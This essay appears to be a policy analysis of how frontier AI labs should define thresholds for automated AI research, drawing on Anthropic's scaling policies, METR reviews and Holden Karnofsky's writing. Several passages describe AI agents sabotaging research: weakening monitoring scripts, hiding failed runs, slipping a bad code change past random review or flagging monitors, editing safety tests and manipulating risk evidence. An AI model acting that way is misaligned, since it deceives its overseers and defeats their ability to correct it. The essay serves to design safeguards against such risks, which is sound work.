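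More evidence may not settle the matter quickly, because people can disagree about whether something has already happened. In the Cybernews survey, conducted over nine days in October, 26.2% of researchers said that AI able to improve itself with little human help already exists, while 35% thought it was between three and 25 years away.

A company can shorten the delay by treating a threshold as met unless it can show otherwise, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required. The trigger date could then come before AI can do the job, and how much earlier depends on how good the company's evidence is.

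## Which definition should trigger safeguards

The whole-role definition usually triggers safeguards later than the most-tasks definition. This is a problem only if the danger begins before the safeguards are ready, so the choice depends on where the danger comes from and how long the safeguards take to prepare.

### The case for the whole role

The argument for waiting has three steps. Automated research is dangerous because it could run without people. While even one task still needs a person, it can't run without people. So a company can wait until AI can do the whole job before it adds safeguards.

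The first step fits a common description of the danger. Fortune (2026) explains recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic has warned about, as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors "without humans driving each step". In such a lab, nobody would be able to notice that a new model's goals had gone wrong, and human working hours would no longer slow the work.

But AI can also do harm while people are still involved in the research. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although people still closely directed most of its research. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Full automation would probably make such risks worse.

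The last step would fail even if the first two were true, because a company needs time to build safeguards. If it starts building them on the day AI can do the whole job, it will be unprotected until they are finished.

### What a person with one small task can oversee

The second step is the most persuasive because a process that includes a person sounds supervised. Suppose a later model does all of a researcher's 40-hour week except the two hours she spends deciding what to try next. She reads her agents' summary and picks one of their suggestions. She can stop a pointless line of work, but she can't tell from the summary whether an agent weakened a monitoring script or left out a run that went badly, which she would have known when she wrote the code herself.

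Suppose also that the agents make 100 code changes that week, and one of them is sabotage. If she opens five at random, she has a 5% chance of opening the bad one, and she still has to recognise it. A monitoring system could point her to suspicious changes, but if she relies on it, she will miss any sabotage it doesn't flag.

A different two-hour task could give her far more control. If she had to approve every training run for the next model, using test results from a separate team, she would be overseeing something important even though she understood little of the day-to-day code. She would need evidence that the AI under review didn't produce, enough knowledge and time to judge it, and the power to reject a run.

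The independent evidence may be the hardest part to keep. Anthropic warns in version 3.4 of its policy that once research is automated, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. It recommends that developers then consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence.

A remaining human task can provide real oversight, but under the whole-role definition the threshold would stay unmet whether that task was approving training runs or proposing minor experiments. The task also limits how fast research can go, but if it takes two hours of a 40-hour week, research could still run at up to 20 times its old speed.

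The whole-role definition still has a strong advantage, because a single well-documented failure at an essential task is enough for a company to show that it hasn't been met. It also suits drastic safeguards, such as stopping training, because "AI can now do the whole job" is a reason people outside the company can understand.

### The case for a task share

Supporters of an earlier trigger argue that the danger grows before full automation and that safeguards take time to put in place, so the trigger has to come while people still do part of the job.

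In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, but was "uncertain" whether that was enough to make the risk low.

METR gave the example of a company where AI executes all the research, including engineering, running experiments and analysing results, while people choose the overall direction. It argued that this could still massively increase the rate of AI progress and cause the dangers that Anthropic's argument was meant to rule out. In the invented week, this AI would do most of the researcher's work, but the whole-role definition would require no safeguards.

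METR didn't estimate how large the increase would be, and a shortage of computing power could keep it small. But the example shows a gap in the original argument even if it isn't a forecast.

The best evidence on how long safeguards take comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching its higher 2025 thresholds within two years. People generally thought those thresholds required protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it about as severely.

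If he is right, moving the trigger from 100% of the job to 80% would not leave enough time for the hardest safeguards, but it could leave enough for better monitoring, complete logs and a written safety case. Governments face a similar problem. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds support for the claim that AI research is moving rapidly towards full automation, but much less certainty about how far this will speed up progress or what risks it will bring. It still recommends some preparation now, partly because a later political backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

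### Objections to a percentage

Nothing special happens to a lab at a task share of 80% rather than 70% or 90%, so critics can reasonably question the choice of threshold. But a company can choose the number by working backwards from how long it needs to put safeguards in place.

The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. Suppose a company needs eight months to build its safeguards and wants them ready by the time AI leads 80% of the work. If its share keeps rising at that rate, the company must start building them at 48%. But if the share follows a bell curve fitted to the February and August figures, it will rise from about 8% to 80% in those eight months, so the company must start at about 8%. The right trigger therefore depends on a forecast that nobody can make with much confidence, which is a good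 reason to set the trigger low and make the first safeguards inexpensive.

A company could also raise or lower the share of tasks it counts as automated by relabelling them, and the whole-role definition has the same weakness. Fixing the task list in advance removes most of this problem, especially if outsiders hold a copy.

The objection about early alarms is harder to answer. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't convince anyone that it is high. He expects companies to spend a long time there, and thinks a company that slowed down alone during that time would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. He also warns that when staff find a safeguard unreasonable, they tend to follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

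Anthropic has already withdrawn one early trigger. Its first policy required stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to act and replicate itself autonomously. According to the change log in version 2.2 of the policy, the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing in October 2024, because it had decided that those abilities didn't need the stronger safeguards at the levels it first considered. Another early trigger with heavy consequences is likely to be withdrawn too.

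These are arguments against attaching a pause to an early trigger. They are much weaker against attaching a report, better logs or closer monitoring, because a company can introduce these without convincing anyone that a catastrophe is near. With a mild early trigger, the company may keep writing reports and never prepare anything stronger, so the first stage should include a dated plan for the second.

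### The burden of proof

The definition may matter less than what a company has to do when it isn't sure whether AI has met it. In the earlier example of a role with ten equal tasks, AI could do eight of them 16 months after the average date for a task and all ten after 37 months. Suppose the company's estimate of the first date has a standard deviation of six months, and its estimate of the second has one of a year, because the whole role is harder to test. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve, the safeguards are due in these months.

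| Definition | Company must act unless it is 95% sure AI is below the threshold | Company must act only when it is 95% sure AI has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of tasks | Month 6 | Month 26 |
| Whole role | Month 17 | Month 57 |

A whole-role threshold can therefore trigger safeguards before an 80% threshold does, if the company using the whole-role threshold has to prove that its model is safe without them and the company using the 80% threshold can wait for proof of danger. Vague wording widens the gap because it adds uncertainty, which brings safeguards forward under the first rule and delays them under the second.

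Anthropic's 2025 policy used the first rule. A footnote anticipated "a substantial period" in which models weren't demonstrably close to a threshold but the company couldn't rule out that they had reached it.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because, as Karnofsky explains, it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

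The rule had less effect on the entry-level research threshold. Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 below that threshold mainly because of the staff survey that METR later found inadequate. A strict reader could argue that Anthropic should have treated it as crossed, though Anthropic's safeguards would hardly have changed.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, so the company judged whether it had met its own burden of proof. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the abilities in the higher thresholds. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.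 The more a threshold would restrict a company, the more it needs somebody else to decide whether the company has ruled out that its models meet it.

Anthropic's current wording largely reverses the burden of proof. Under version 3.4, the company considers the threshold met "if we determine" that its models could replace its research staff or that progress has doubled. In August 2026 it said that progress had not doubled, but that it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Falling confidence could have been enough to trigger safeguards under the 2025 rule, but it isn't under the current wording. The company can still act on a doubling it only expects, and it has to find only that AI plausibly caused much of the doubling.

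### Matching definitions to dangers

People have several concerns about automated research, and the share of a job that AI can do is at best an indirect measure of each.

| Danger | What it depends on | What a company could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI systems at work inside the company | What they can change, and whether anyone would notice | Permissions, monitoring, and tests of whether a model can hide harmful work |
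| Loss of human understanding | How much important work nobody can explain | Audits in which staff explain a sample of AI's work |
| Fast growth in AI capabilities | How quickly models improve, and how much of that comes from AI | Benchmark trends, efficiency of training methods, spending on research |

A model that does only 5% of a researcher's work could still commit serious sabotage if that 5% includes editing the safety tests for its successor. Anthropic's version 3.4 has a separate threshold for this danger. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people. The threshold doesn't specify a role or a share of tasks. When the risk first becomes plausible, the safety argument can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the model can't do.

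A company worried about sabotage has no reason to wait until AI can automate a researcher's job before addressing this danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carried out before any of the four had automated that job.

Loss of understanding is tied more closely to the share of tasks AI does, because people generally know less about work they didn't do, but the connection is loose. A lab where AI does 80% of the work and researchers can explain all of it is in a better position than one where AI does 40% and nobody reads the results. A company can use the task share to decide when to start auditing its staff's understanding, but it needs the audit to find out whether they still understand the work.

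The pace of progress is the most direct measure of fast growth, but a company can measure a change in pace only after it happens. METR recommends also tracking earlier signs, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on the inputs to AI research. Tests of how much of the job a model can do give another early sign. The whole-role definition is also useful here, because once AI can do every task, human working hours no longer limit the speed of research. But much of the acceleration could happen before then.

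### Combining the definitions

Anthropic's 2025 policy combined a task-based checkpoint with a role-based threshold. The checkpoint gave the company time to prepare, but it covered only software engineering, so it gave no warning about judgement. The policy also had nothing between the checkpoint and automation of the entire junior role, and METR's example falls in that gap.

A second design combines a share with a few named critical tasks, such as choosing research directions or changing the code that trains the next model. If the threshold requires 80% of the hours *and* the critical tasks, it is reached later than a simple share and is closer to the whole-role definition. If it requires 80% *or* any critical task done without human approval, it is reached earlier. The second version is better for preventing sabotage because it applies as soon as a company lets AI do a critical task without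 approval, however little other work AI does.

A published list of residual tasks is useful with any of these designs because it lets outsiders check a claim that AI hasn't automated the whole role. However, the list can't trigger safeguards by itself.

Anthropic's current wording, "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate", takes effect when either condition is met. It would cover METR's example if the acceleration were large enough. Its weakness is that both conditions describe the same late stage. For instance, Anthropic must then get an outside review of its risk report if it has significantly redacted the report, but such a review would already be useful once progress had sped up by 50%.

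### A sample wording

A company could combine the best parts of these designs in two stages:

> We will apply the first set of safeguards unless we can show that AI can lead less than a quarter of a junior researcher's work. We will measure the work in hours, use our task list from January 2025, and subtract the extra time people spend directing and checking AI. We will also apply these safeguards before we let AI change training code, monitoring or safety tests without a person's approval. We will apply the second set unless we can name a task on that list that AI does worse than our junior researchers, and give outside reviewers examples of its failures. A task doesn't count if people do it only because of a rule or a preference. We will also apply the second set if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace.

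The first set might include complete logs of the AI's work, closer monitoring, a written assessment of sabotage risk and a plan with dates for the second set. The second might include much stronger security and a full safety case, which outside reviewers would have to accept before the company trained a more capable model. The company should choose measures it can finish. Karnofsky found that ambitious but achievable goals pushed Anthropic to improve its safeguards, while unreachable goals distorted its planning.

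"Lead" means AL4 or above on Epoch AI's scale. In the invented 40-hour week, the model leads two tasks, writing code and running jobs, which take 15 hours. Subtracting the three extra hours people spend reviewing its code leaves the model's share at 12 hours out of 40, or 30%. The first stage applies, even though the model is far from replacing the researcher.

The second stage doesn't apply yet, because the company can show reviewers that the model usually proposes worse experiments than a junior researcher does. The company can't cite meetings, code review or approvals as tasks that still need people, because people do those only out of preference or because of a rule. It also can't cite deciding what to try next unless it has examples of the model choosing badly, because uncertainty about how well the model would choose isn't evidence of failure.

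Suppose the next model proposes experiments as well as a junior does, and the company can't find another task that the model does worse than a junior. The second stage then applies immediately, even if people still spend seven hours a week on the job. If the safeguards applied only once the researcher's post was empty, they might come years later.

METR's example is a harder test. If AI led all 33 hours of the work it can do in the hypothetical week, its share would be 30 hours, or 75%, after subtracting the extra review. The first stage would have applied long before then. But if people still proposed better experiments and progress was only 1.8 times as fast as before, the second stage wouldn't apply. A company that considers this too late could lower the pace required for the second stage to 1.5 times, but it would then have to measure a smaller change reliably.

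Near the threshold, a single hour of coding can also decide whether the safeguards apply. If the model led eight of the ten hours of coding, its share would be exactly 25% and the first stage would still apply. At seven hours its share would be 22.5%, and the company could avoid the safeguards if it could prove that figure. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about one hour, so the company should let the outside reviewers settle such cases and should apply the safeguards if the reviewers can't agree.
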